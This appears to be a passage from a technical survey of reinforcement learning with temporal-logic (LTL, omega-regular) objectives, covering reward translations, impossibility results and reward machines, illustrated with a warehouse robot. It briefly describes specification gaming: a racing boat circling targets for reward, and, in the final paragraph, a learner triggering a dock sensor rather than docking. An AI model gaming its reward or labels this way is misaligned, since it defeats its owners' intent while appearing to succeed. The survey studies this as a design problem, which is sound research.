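Hahn and colleagues compared four schemes on 11 models in 207,900 training runs. The fourth scheme gave a reward of 1 for each marked transition and had no sink. They already knew that it could favour the wrong policy. The table gives the shortest training times, in seconds, among settings that produced a nearly optimal policy.

| Model | Reward only at the sink | 1 per marked transition, with sink | Biased discounting | 1 per marked transition, no sink |
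|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Rabin pairs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| Grid with random wind | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| Large frozen lake | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |

A user without a model of the environment cannot check whether a policy is nearly optimal. The experimenters therefore also selected settings as such a user might, by keeping those with the highest learned values. The fastest of these settings failed the model checker's test on 6 of the 11 models with the sink reward, on 7 with the version that adds a reward at every marked transition, and on 2 with biased discounting. The version with a reward at every marked transition did badly because Q-learning overestimated its values by a factor of up to about 3.5, so the highest values were often the least accurate.

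The simple reward passed this test every time, even on the model designed to make it fail. On that model, the reliable policy doesn't maximise the simple reward, so Q-learning can only have produced it by not converging. Longer or better training could have led to the wrong policy. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes the software tool, lists the available reward schemes and warns that one of them may produce sub-optimal strategies.

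### Learning without resets

All of these methods train in episodes, and for some specifications they depend on it. For example, the automaton for "eventually stay in the dock forever, or eventually stay out of it forever" commits to one alternative and can never switch. If the agent commits too early, it can try again in the next episode, which it could not do if it were learning during a single endless run.

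Kazemi and colleagues let the agent reset the automaton to its starting state at any time without resetting the environment, so the robot stays where it is. The agent receives 1 for each marked transition, a penalty c for each reset, and 0 otherwise. It maximises its limit-average reward, with no sink or discounting.

Forgetting the past like this is safe only if the past cannot violate the specification. Kazemi and colleagues therefore require absolute liveness, which means that some run satisfies the specification and that any satisfying run still satisfies it after a finite stretch is added to the front. In LTL, φ is then equivalent to F φ. GF dock, FG lane and F charger meet this requirement. G ¬hazard does not, because adding a hazard step to the front violates it. G(request → F served) also fails, because a run with no requests and no deliveries satisfies it, but adding a request to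 the front of that run violates it. Of the warehouse owner's three demands, the method can handle only the docking one as written. It can handle weaker versions of the others, such as FG ¬hazard, which allows any finite number of hazard steps.

The method also requires a communicating environment, in which the robot can get from every state to every other. This rules out the building with the dead end. In a communicating environment, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1, so a plain reward for each marked transition works, even though it failed in the second counterexample. The robot can always leave a poor loop for the best one, so under an optimal policy it earns the same average reward wherever it settles. If that average is positive, every loop where it might settle contains a marked transition.

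The penalty c has to be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. If a policy resets on a fraction q of its steps, its average reward is at most qc + (1 − q), whereas a policy that eventually stops resetting earns at least 0. For a policy that resets once every 50 steps, a penalty below −50 is enough. The general threshold, like ζ, depends on the environment, because it depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting forever.

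The guarantee covers policies that depend only on the current state of the product. A policy with unlimited memory could stay in the marked lane for one step, leave and reset, stay for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. Its penalties would become so rare that its average reward would match that of a robot that never leaves the lane, but it would violate FG lane.

For the learning itself, Kazemi and colleagues use differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward and compares each reward r with it:

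$$d=r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha d,\qquad \bar r\leftarrow\bar r+\eta\alpha d$$

α and η set the step sizes. To save time, the implementation also resets the automaton, with the same penalty, whenever it enters a state from which it can no longer reach a marked transition.

An experiment compared this method with the sink reward and the two-factor scheme on ten models. Each method had 200 random settings per model, and training for each setting lasted 10 million steps without resetting the environment. On many models, no setting of either older method produced a policy with any chance of success. On every model, at least one setting of the new method produced a policy that succeeded with probability 1. When the older methods could reset the environment and all three were tuned by hand, the results were mixed. The new method was the fastest on three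 models, but on a grid with 1,296 states it took 16.4 seconds, compared with 3.1 for the two-factor scheme.

### Ranking a specification above an ordinary reward

An owner may also want the robot to earn as much as possible while satisfying the specification. Suppose it earns 1 for each step of work, and a trip to the dock takes two steps, which earn nothing. A robot that docks after every k steps of work satisfies GF dock and earns an average of k/(k + 2) per step, or 0.98 for k = 98. No policy with finite memory can average 1 and still satisfy GF dock, because it must dock at some positive frequency. But a policy that makes each gap between dockings longer than the last can do both.

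Kazemi and colleagues turn this ranking into a single average-reward problem by adding one bit of memory. While the bit is 0, the agent collects its ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, the agent earns less at every step than the lowest ordinary reward. Taking a marked transition resets the bit to 0. The agent can also reset it without a marked transition, but only at a large penalty. The agent therefore collects ordinary reward most of the time but must occasionally show that it can still make progress on the specification.

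For any tolerance ε, a small enough β and a large enough penalty ensure that the best policy satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability and earns within ε of the highest average reward possible at that probability. If β shrinks towards 0 during the run, this gap in reward disappears, but the policy needs unlimited memory. In seven test environments, all the learned policies satisfied their specifications with probability 1. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum in six environments and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

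This method cannot put G ¬hazard first, because safety properties like this are not absolute liveness properties. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) instead ranks safety first, the rest of the LTL specification second and the quality of control third. The thesis also extends the discounted rewards to parity conditions in games, where the learner must succeed against an adversary.

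## Which specifications can no reward function capture?

The reward schemes described so far all require the designer to guess a number, because the right value depends on transition probabilities the learner does not know. A cleverer scheme might avoid the guess.

Alur and colleagues state exactly what such a scheme would have to do. They require an optimality-preserving translation to be a computable function that takes the states S, the actions A, the starting state, the labels and the specification φ, and returns a reward specification R such that

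$$\text{for every }P:\quad \mathrm{Opt}(P,R)\subseteq\mathrm{Opt}(P,\varphi).$$

Opt(P, R) is the set of policies that maximise the reward when the transition probabilities are P, and Opt(P, φ) is the set that maximise the probability of satisfying φ. The designer must choose R without knowing P, so the same R must work for every P. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, and the robot would have nothing to learn, because the designer could calculate the best policy from P and give a reward of 1 at each step for as long as the robot had followed it.

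### Why discounted rewards fail

Suppose the robot must reach its charger (F charger) and receives a reward of 1 when it first arrives. A slow route always gets there at step 100. A fast route gets there at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise strands the robot forever. The slow route is better for F charger, but its discounted reward is γ¹⁰⁰, against 0.9γ for the fast one. The learner therefore prefers the slow route only if

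$$\gamma^{99}>0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma>0.9^{1/99}\approx0.9989.$$

A longer delay requires a higher discount factor:

| Arrival step on the slow route | γ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99894 |
| 1,000 | 0.999895 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999895 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999989 |

If the designer fixes γ at 0.9999, the learner chooses correctly only when the slow route takes at most 1,054 steps. Knowing the number of states doesn't help the designer choose γ, because a single door that rarely opens can make the route arbitrarily slow even in a tiny building.

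Alur and colleagues prove that no other discounted reward does better. Their counterexample has four states, which we can call the start, the charger, a lift and a pit. From the start, the robot can either take a ramp, which leads to the charger with probability p and to the pit otherwise, or enter the lift, whose door opens onto the charger with probability q at each step. We can scale any discounted reward so that each step earns between 0 and 1.

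1. Let p = 1 and q = 0. The ramp always leads to the charger and the lift never does, so the ramp must earn more than the lift. Call the difference ε.
2. Choose a step t so late that all rewards after it add up to only a small fraction of ε.
3. Make q positive, but so small that the door almost certainly stays shut until step t. The lift's expected reward barely changes.
4. Lower p to just below 1. The ramp's expected reward barely changes either, so the ramp still earns more.

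But the robot now reaches the charger with probability 1 by the lift and only with probability p by the ramp, so the reward favours the wrong policy. The argument doesn't depend on any limit on memory, so it also applies to rewards that depend on the robot's entire history.

A similar argument covers safety if a hazard replaces the charger. With p = 1 and q = 0, the lift is safe forever and the ramp is not, so the lift must earn more reward. After the same small changes, the lift still earns more, even though a robot in the lift will eventually meet the hazard with probability 1, while the ramp avoids it with probability 1 − p.

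Finitary requirements don't have this problem. If the horizon is H, the designer can give a single reward at step H to runs that have met the requirement. Every policy's expected discounted reward is then its probability of meeting the requirement multiplied by the same constant.

Even with complete knowledge of P, a discounted reward cannot rank all policies as a specification does. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a small change in a policy can change its discounted reward only slightly, whereas its satisfaction probability can jump. Suppose a robot beside a ledge steps off with probability x at each time step. It satisfies G ¬hazard with probability 1 if x = 0, and with probability 0 if x is positive. If a discounted reward gives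 every positive x the same score, it must, by continuity, give x = 0 that score too.

### Limit averages and rare visits

Limit-average objectives do not discount later rewards, and with a little memory they capture both reachability and safety. A reward machine provides this memory. It is a finite automaton that gives rewards depending on its current state and the latest step. For F charger, Alur and colleagues use a two-state machine that gives 0 until the robot reaches the charger and 1 at every step afterwards. A run that reaches the charger at step one million still has a long-run average of 1, and a run that never reaches it has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the specification. For G ¬hazard, the machine gives 1 until the first hazard step and 0 afterwards.

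Both machines read only labels, so they work in any environment. No machine of this kind works for GF dock. A reward of 1 for each docking gives too low an average to a robot that docks rarely, and a larger machine has the same problem with robots that dock even more rarely. Suppose a machine gives 1 at each docking and at the 49 steps after it. A robot that docks every 40 steps averages 1, as it should, but one that docks every 1,000 steps averages only 0.05. A gamble that leads to constant docking with probability 0.9, and to no docking otherwise, averages 0.9. The gamble therefore has a higher average than docking every 1,000 steps, even though docking every 1,000 steps satisfies GF dock with probability 1.

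Alur and colleagues extend this argument to every finite machine that reads only labels:

1. If the robot docks at every step, the machine eventually repeats a cycle of its states. It also does so if the robot never docks. Any cycle with constant docking must have a higher average reward than any cycle without docking, because some environment offers a choice between the two. There are finitely many cycles, so the difference is always at least some ε > 0.
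2. Some cycle without docking has a detour that includes a docking step and leads back to the cycle.
3. Let the robot go round this cycle m times, take the detour, and repeat forever. It satisfies GF dock, but for large m its average reward is within ε/2 of the average for never docking.
4. Offer the robot a choice between this pattern and a gamble that leads to constant docking with probability p and to no docking otherwise. If p is close enough to 1, the gamble earns more.

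The machine's finite memory is essential here. A device that could count without limit could give a reward of 1 at step n whenever the robot had docked within the last √n steps. In a finite environment, a robot that keeps docking under a finite-memory policy almost surely has gaps between dockings that grow much more slowly than √n, so its average reward would be 1, while a robot that stopped docking would average 0.

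### A machine that records what is possible

Alur and colleagues left open whether a finite machine could capture every LTL formula if the designer built it for a particular set of states and actions. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that such a machine can, and that the same is true for all omega-regular specifications.

They first showed that some memory is necessary. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once:

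$$(\neg\text{petrol})\;\mathsf{U}\;(\text{petrol}\land\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{petrol})$$

At each step, the car can stay where it is or set off for the station, from which it returns. A memoryless reward depends only on the current transition, so a car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same limit average as a car that never visits: the reward for staying put. No memoryless reward can therefore make only the correct policies optimal, even if the designer knows P. A reward machine solves the problem by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 only while the count is exactly one.

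Counting visits is not enough for every specification. In another of their examples, which carries over to the warehouse, a robot in a hall can take a corridor that leads to constant docking with probability p and to a dead end otherwise, or it can wait for a lift that takes it to the dock and back. If the lift never comes, only the corridor can satisfy GF dock, so a step of constant docking must earn more than a step of waiting. If the lift comes once in a million steps, waiting satisfies GF dock with probability 1, but its average reward is still almost exactly the reward for waiting. When p is close to but below 1, the corridor therefore has the higher average reward, even though it satisfies GF dock only with probability p. The reward would have to depend on whether the lift ever comes, and adding the state of the automaton for GF dock does not provide that information, because the automaton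 returns to Away soon after each docking.

Suppose for now that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, and can therefore find the good end components of the product MDP. Within each one, Le and colleagues select a smaller good component with just one permitted action in each state. The machine gives 1 for each step in a selected component, but if the robot takes any other action there, it gives 0 forever after. In the earlier building with a loop between the dock and an aisle, the permitted action is to keep driving. If every step in a good end component earned 1, a robot could collect the reward by waiting in the aisle forever without docking.

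Under this translation, a robot that waits in the aisle once and then circles the loop forever earns no reward, even though it satisfies GF dock. The translation is still valid because it only has to rank the right policies highest, and the best policy never needs to wait.

When the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to keep three things in memory:

- the state of the specification automaton
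- the set E of product transitions that the robot has taken so far
- a flag that shows whether the robot has departed from a permitted action since it last discovered a new transition

At each step, the machine selects good components as if E were the complete map. It gives 1 if the robot is in a selected component and the flag is clear, and 0 otherwise. A new transition clears the flag, because it may change which components are good.

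At first the robot earns no reward in the hall, because E contains only the transition from the hall back to itself. Once the lift has taken the robot to the dock and back, E contains a loop through the dock. From then on the robot earns 1 at every step, including the million or so steps it spends waiting for the next lift. The unrewarded early steps do not affect the limit average.

The map in E can be wrong for a while, but not forever. If a robot keeps taking the same actions in the same states, it almost surely sees all their possible outcomes. A component in which it earns 1 forever is therefore truly closed and truly good. Conversely, a robot that reaches a truly good component can follow the permitted actions there and average 1. For every P, this gives

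$$J_R(\pi)\le J_\varphi(\pi)\ \text{ for every }\pi,\qquad \sup_\pi J_R(\pi)=\sup_\pi J_\varphi(\pi),$$

where J_R is the expected limit average. Any policy that reaches the best possible reward must therefore also have the best possible satisfaction probability.

This is consistent with the theorems of Alur and colleagues. Their result about F charger and G ¬hazard concerns discounted rewards, while the machine built by Le and colleagues uses limit averages. Their result about GF dock concerns machines that read only labels. During a long wait for the lift, such a machine reads "no dock" again and again, just as it would if the robot were stuck somewhere with no dock, so it cannot tell the two situations apart for long. The machine built by Le and colleagues reads states and actions, and it has a record that the hall leads to the dock. Alur and colleagues also fix the machine before constructing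 an environment with gaps too long for it, whereas Le and colleagues build a machine large enough for states and actions that are already fixed, and only the probabilities can change afterwards.

The drawback of this machine is its size. A building with six states and two actions in each, paired with a two-state automaton, has 6 · 2 · 2 · 6 = 144 conceivable product transitions, so E has 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible values. A single run reaches few of these values, because E can only grow and so changes at most 144 times. But a learner that keeps a separate table entry for each machine state may have to start learning again after each change. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

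### Policies that are almost optimal

Learners rarely find an exactly optimal policy, so it matters what a reward guarantees for nearly optimal ones. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if, for every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. They prove that no robust translation exists from safety specifications to discounted rewards. The result holds even if the designer can alter the environment, for instance by adding a sink, provided that each step of the altered environment uses at most one step of the real one.

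The obstacle is that safety is sensitive to tiny errors in P in a way that discounted rewards are not. Suppose a robot can stay in its bay, which is safe, or take a ramp that always leads to a hazard. It should stay. Now suppose the probabilities change by δ, so that each step in the bay has a risk δ of meeting the hazard, and the ramp leads to permanent safety with probability δ. Staying forever now satisfies G ¬hazard with probability 0, so the best policy takes the ramp at once. With a discounted reward, however, a policy that is best after a small enough change in P must have been nearly best before it. If the translation were robust, taking the ramp would therefore have been nearly optimal for safety under the original probabilities, but under those it always leads to the hazard.

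Le and colleagues' translation is robust because a policy's reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability and the two have the same maximum. This is possible because limit averages are themselves sensitive to tiny errors in P. The difficulty is now in maximising the average rather than in the translation. Their algorithm finds an optimal policy in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes.

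### Tasks that are sets of policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues study the limits of reward without using logic. In one version, they define a task as a set of acceptable policies, each assigning one action to every state. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, expresses the task if it makes all the acceptable policies optimal and all others worse.

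Some simple tasks fail this test. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where four policies are acceptable. A smaller example with two states and two actions shows why. Suppose the agent must choose a different action in each state, which two policies do. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that choose the same action in both states are also optimal.

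In nearly every setting they tested, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, treated each set as a task, and used a linear program to check whether any Markov reward expressed it. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know exactly where the agent will operate.

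Temporal specifications can easily express some of these tasks. With labels for the directions of movement, the grid task is G north ∨ G south ∨ G east ∨ G west. Its automaton stores the first move, and a reward function that can use this memory need only reward the robot for repeating that move. Temporal specifications cannot express others. In one example from Abel and colleagues, one policy is acceptable and another is not, although they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same runs, so no specification can distinguish them.

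### Is every goal a matter of maximising reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and prefer one policy to another if its histories are preferred at every sufficiently late step. A Markov reward can then represent the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

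- Completeness: any two distributions can be compared.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom concerns time. Putting the same transition t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The worth u of a history h then obeys

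$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough.

F charger satisfies all five. Let r = 1 and γ = 0 for a step at the charger, and r = 0 and γ = 1 elsewhere. A history is then worth 1 if it includes the charger and 0 otherwise. Alur and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because it assumes discount factors below 1. GF dock fits less well, since no finite history determines whether it holds. Biased discounting has the required form, with r = 1 and γ = ζ at marked transitions and r = 0 and γ = 1 elsewhere, but the right ζ depends on P.

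Omega-regular specifications are therefore consistent with the broad idea that a goal is an expected utility, because the probability of satisfying one is the expected value of a utility that is 1 for acceptable runs and 0 for all others. But they show that a designer who does not know P cannot always express a goal as a discounted sum of rewards. For GF dock, even a limit average needs a machine built for the particular environment.

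Other goals that combine specifications with rewards violate the axioms. Suppose an owner wants the highest earnings among policies that satisfy G ¬hazard with probability at least 0.95. Plan A satisfies it with probability 0.95 and earns 10, while plan B satisfies it with probability 0.93 and earns 20, so the owner prefers A. An equal mixture of A and a plan that is always safe but earns nothing satisfies the specification with probability 0.975 and earns 5 on average. The same mixture with B satisfies it with probability 0.965 and earns 10. Both mixtures meet the threshold, so the owner prefers the one with B, which violates independence. An owner who ranks safety strictly above earnings violates continuity, because no gain in earnings can make up for any added risk.

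Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose treating reward as one of several languages for goals. They list temporal logic, average reward, constrained objectives and strict priorities as more expressive than Markov reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a different objection, that a reward cannot represent incomparable goals, where neither is better and they are not equally good. Replacing the reward with a single specification does not help, because satisfaction probabilities are numbers and so also place all policies in one order.

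## What can omega-regular specifications not say about behaviour?

Rewards are not alone in having limits. A policy can satisfy its specification with probability 1 and still disappoint its owner.

### Rates and delays

Suppose one robot docks at every tenth step and another docks at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the gap doubling each time. In the first million steps, the first robot docks 100,000 times and the second docks 20 times. Both satisfy GF dock. A robot that does not dock for a million steps and then docks regularly also satisfies it.

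No omega-regular specification can require the robot to spend at least a tenth of its steps at the dock in the long run. As with a fixed period, a finite automaton cannot distinguish a long absence from some longer ones, so it would also accept some runs that fall below one tenth. A limit-average reward measures such frequencies, and the method of Kazemi and colleagues can give such a reward lower priority than a specification.

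A deadline such as "never go more than 50 steps without docking" rules out long absences, but random delays in the environment may make the robot certain to miss it eventually. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a softer alternative, adapted from a logic by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and each run gets a value between 0 and 1. If the robot first reaches its charger at step n, F charger has value λⁿ. If it first meets a hazard at step n, G ¬hazard has value 1 − λⁿ. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, and "and" takes the lower of two values.

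For GF dock, with factor λ₁ for G and λ₂ for F, these rules give

$$1-\max_{(n,m)}\ \lambda_1^{\,n}\,\big(1-\lambda_2^{\,m}\big),$$

where each pair (n, m) is a stretch without docking that starts at step n and lasts m steps. Long absences cost more than short ones, and early absences cost more than late ones. With λ₁ = 0.999 and λ₂ = 0.99, the values are:

| Robot's behaviour | GF dock | Discounted value |
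|---|---|---|
| Docks at every tenth step | Satisfied | 0.91 |
| Docks at every tenth step for 10,000 steps, then never again | Violated | 0.91 |
| Docks at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Satisfied | 0.29 |
| Never docks | Violated | 0 |

The discounted formula distinguishes the diligent robot from the one with doubling absences, but it gives the first two robots exactly the same value. It no longer requires the robot to continue forever. Discounting does allow Alur and colleagues to obtain a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee.

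Discounting also gives partial credit for contradictions. No run satisfies "always stay at the gate, and eventually leave it", but with λ = 0.99, a robot that leaves after 69 steps scores about 0.5 on the discounted version, the best possible score. The robot has to count to 69 to do this, or to 693 with λ = 0.999. If different operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory. If all the factors are equal, finite memory is enough, and a reward machine with discounted rewards reproduces the formula's values exactly.

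### Degrees of success

Suppose a robot can carry parcels level, tilted or upside down, and its owner prefers level to tilted and tilted to upside down. If nothing is random, each of the three policies produces a single run, which either satisfies or violates a given LTL formula. No LTL formula can therefore strictly rank all three policies, but rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can. The example follows a proof by Subramani and colleagues, who use an environment with one state and three actions.

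The owner could instead use two specifications in order of priority, "never upside down" and then "always level". The level carrier satisfies both, the tilted carrier satisfies only the first, and the third robot satisfies neither. Each additional grade of behaviour needs another specification.

Subramani and colleagues compare ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. They use whole rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. The table shows four rankings based on their examples, for rewards that depend only on the latest transition.

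| Ranking | Discounted reward | Limit average | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level above tilted above upside down | Yes | Yes | No |
| The upper of two corridors that lead to the same room | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never step off a ledge, with every positive chance of doing so equally bad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use each of three tools at least once, however rarely | No | No | Yes |

The limit average fails on the corridors because rewards from any finite number of initial steps don't affect it. In the last row, each policy picks a tool at every step with fixed probabilities. A policy satisfies the LTL formula with probability 1 if it gives all three tools a positive probability, and with probability 0 otherwise. Under both kinds of reward, a policy's score is a weighted average of the three tools' rewards. All policies that use all three tools can get the same score only if the tools' rewards are equal,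 but then a policy that never uses one of the tools gets that score too.

LTL and rewards can therefore each express rankings that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues compare only policies that depend on the current state alone, but if a method cannot express a ranking of these policies, it still cannot do so when policies with memory are included. Their comparison does not measure how hard each kind of objective is to optimise.

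### Adding rewards to a specification

A designer can combine an omega-regular condition with rewards. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) attaches a reward to each transition of a Büchi automaton. The agent must first maximise its probability of satisfying the Büchi condition, then maximise its discounted reward among the policies that do so. For example, the condition can require an office robot to keep delivering mail and coffee, while the rewards mildly favour collecting the mail first so that the coffee stays hot.

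In another example from Hahn and colleagues, a robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order. They use a machine with five states. It stays in each of four states until the robot reaches the next room, and the fifth gives a reward of 1 and starts a new round. A dangling electrical wire blocks the direct path from A to B. The robot can take a longer route or try to fix the wire. Trying to fix it permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise shortens every later round.

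Suppose a long round takes 40 steps and a short one 24. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe policy earns about 2.0 and the risky one about 2.9, so the risky policy is better on reward alone. If the designer marks the fifth state in the Büchi condition, the safe policy satisfies it with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.8. The safe policy then ranks higher, because satisfaction probability is compared before reward.

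To make this order of priority learnable, Hahn and colleagues divide each run into two phases:

1. In the first phase, the agent collects the ordinary rewards without discounting. After each step, the phase ends with probability 1 − λ. The chance that it lasts beyond k steps is λᵏ, so the expected total equals the discounted reward.
2. In the second phase, the ordinary rewards stop. The earlier sink scheme, with its parameter ζ, takes over, but reaching the sink pays a large reward f instead of 1.

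For ζ close to 1, the best total is approximately the best discounted reward available without lowering the satisfaction probability, plus f times that probability. The first phase can end at any step, so from the start the agent must protect its chance of satisfying the condition. The reward f must be large enough that no gain in ordinary reward outweighs a drop in that chance. In the patrol with the round lengths above, the gamble gains about 0.9 in reward and loses nearly 0.2 in satisfaction probability, so f must be at least about 5. A designer who doesn't know these numbers has to guess f as well as ζ.

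Hahn and colleagues set f to between 10 and 500 in nine case studies with 6 to 1,254 product states. In each, they checked that the values of the policy learned by Q-learning matched the values computed from the full model by linear programming.

The combined objective may have no best policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step of work and nothing for docking, and must dock infinitely often. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, a robot that works for 1,000 steps and then stays docked forever earns only 0.004 less than the maximum of 100. Working longer before docking would earn slightly more, but working forever would violate the condition.

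This weakens one of the uses that Hahn and colleagues propose, preventing specification gaming, where an agent follows its instructions as written but not as intended. They cite a boat-racing game that rewards hitting targets, on the assumption that the agent will also try to finish the race. They propose counting the rewards only if the boat eventually finishes. But if circling among the targets earns more reward than finishing, a nearly optimal boat will circle for a very long time before it finishes, so the designer still needs to set a deadline.

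### Counting without a limit

Suppose the robot may deliver only parcels it has collected, so its deliveries must never outnumber its collections. No finite automaton can check this if the number of parcels in storage has no limit. An automaton with n states must be in the same state after i collections as after j collections, for some i < j ≤ n. It therefore cannot distinguish the two cases when j deliveries follow, although the robot that collected only i parcels has delivered too many.

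If the warehouse holds at most 50 parcels, an automaton with 51 counting states and a rejecting state is enough. The designer can also keep the count in the warehouse's stock system and give the automaton a single label, "stock below zero". The specification is then G ¬belowzero. But with unlimited storage, the environment has infinitely many states, so planning methods for finite MDPs do not apply directly.

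### Attitudes to risk

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) contrasts a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns either 11 or nothing, each with probability one half. Suppose these numbers are parcels delivered by a robot, with a reward of 1 per parcel. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5 compared with 5, but many owners would prefer the robot that reliably delivers 5.

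A specification can express this preference as "eventually deliver at least five parcels", which the reliable robot satisfies with probability 1 and the gambler with probability 0.5. But it treats a robot that delivers four parcels as no better than one that delivers none. Economists usually describe risk aversion with a utility function u whose increases become smaller and smaller, such as the square root. For up to N parcels, a weighted set of specifications can reproduce any such function with u(0) = 0:

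$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{parcels})]=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(u(k)-u(k-1)\big)\cdot\Pr\{\text{at least }k\text{ parcels}\}$$

With the square root, the reliable robot scores 2.24 and the gambler scores 1.66. The designer now maximises a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities instead of a single probability.

Using an ordinary reward does not easily solve this problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. A designer therefore cannot, for example, replace a reward with one whose total is the square root of the original total. Skalse and Abate instead point to algorithms designed for risk-sensitive objectives.

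Owners can also have preferences about the satisfaction probability itself. For example, an owner may consider 0.95 good enough and be indifferent to any improvement. Subramani and colleagues show that no objective that scores each run and averages the scores can express such indifference, so the owner has to state the threshold separately, as a constraint.

### Comparisons between runs

Suppose the robot sometimes carries valuables, and thieves can see whether it takes the left or right corridor. Its route must not reveal what it is carrying. A robot that always goes left reveals nothing, and neither does one that always goes right. Any LTL formula that both robots satisfy in every run must accept all four combinations of cargo and corridor. It therefore also accepts a robot that goes left with valuables and right without them, even though thieves can always tell what that robot is carrying.

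The leak lies in how the runs differ from each other, and LTL examines them one at a time. A requirement on a whole set of runs is a hyperproperty. The logic HyperLTL can express hyperproperties because it has variables for runs:

$$\forall\tau\,\exists\tau'.\ \big(\text{valuable}_\tau\leftrightarrow\neg\text{valuable}_{\tau'}\big)\land\mathsf{G}\big(\text{left}_\tau\leftrightarrow\text{left}_{\tau'}\big)$$

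For every run τ, this formula requires a run τ′ with the other kind of cargo that looks the same from the street, but the two need not be equally likely. A robot that goes left 99% of the time with valuables and 1% of the time without them satisfies the formula, even though its route reveals a great deal about its cargo.

Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HypRL*, train agents on HyperLTL formulas. In their main example, a firefighter and a medic cross a small grid. The medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire there, and the two must stay close enough to communicate. The formula requires a suitable path for the medic for every path of the firefighter. The method has three steps:

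1. Replace "there is a path τ′" with a function that chooses τ′ in response to τ.
2. Turn the formula into a score. For example, the condition "distance below 3" scores 3 minus the distance. "And" and G take the lowest score, while "or" and F take the highest.
3. Train neural networks to maximise the expected score.

Hsu and colleagues evaluate formulas on finite runs, so their scores cannot represent requirements on infinite runs, such as GF dock. They also learn a separate policy for each run variable. That suits a team of agents but not the secrecy example, where both runs must come from the same robot.

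### What the agent could have done

An owner may want the robot always to be able to return to the dock, whether or not it does. Suppose the robot enters a storeroom and stays there in each of two buildings, and the door locks behind it in one but stays open in the other. The two runs have identical labels, so every LTL formula has the same truth value on both, even though the robot can still return only in the building with the open door.

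Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal. They note that LTL describes only what actually happens, whereas computation tree logic (CTL) can express many claims about what is possible. In CTL, A means "on every continuation" and E means "on some continuation", so the requirement becomes AG EF dock. Here E must cover every action available to the robot, including those its policy would never choose.

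GF dock would also guarantee the ability to return, since a robot that keeps returning must always have been able to. But it forces the robot to make unnecessary trips. We can avoid these trips by using a map to label the states that have a route back as "returnable", then requiring G returnable. This is an ordinary safety property, but the labels can become wrong when the building changes, for example when someone changes a lock.

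Rewards have the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a modal task does. They also prove that no single reward does this in all environments, unless the task's dependence on the environment is trivial. They argue that building a new reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to act in environments that the designer does not know. A learner could estimate the "returnable" labels as it explores, but it might have to go through a door to discover that the door locks behind it.

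Modal requirements can be worth this trouble when an agent is trained in a simulator. A robot that only avoids a hazard may pass very close to it, whereas one that also avoids states from which it could quickly reach the hazard has some protection if the simulator underestimates the danger.

### Labels that do not match the world

If the label "dock" comes from a sensor, a robot that keeps the sensor triggered satisfies GF dock without ever docking. A learner that maximises the satisfaction probability will trigger the sensor without docking if that is more reliable than real docking.

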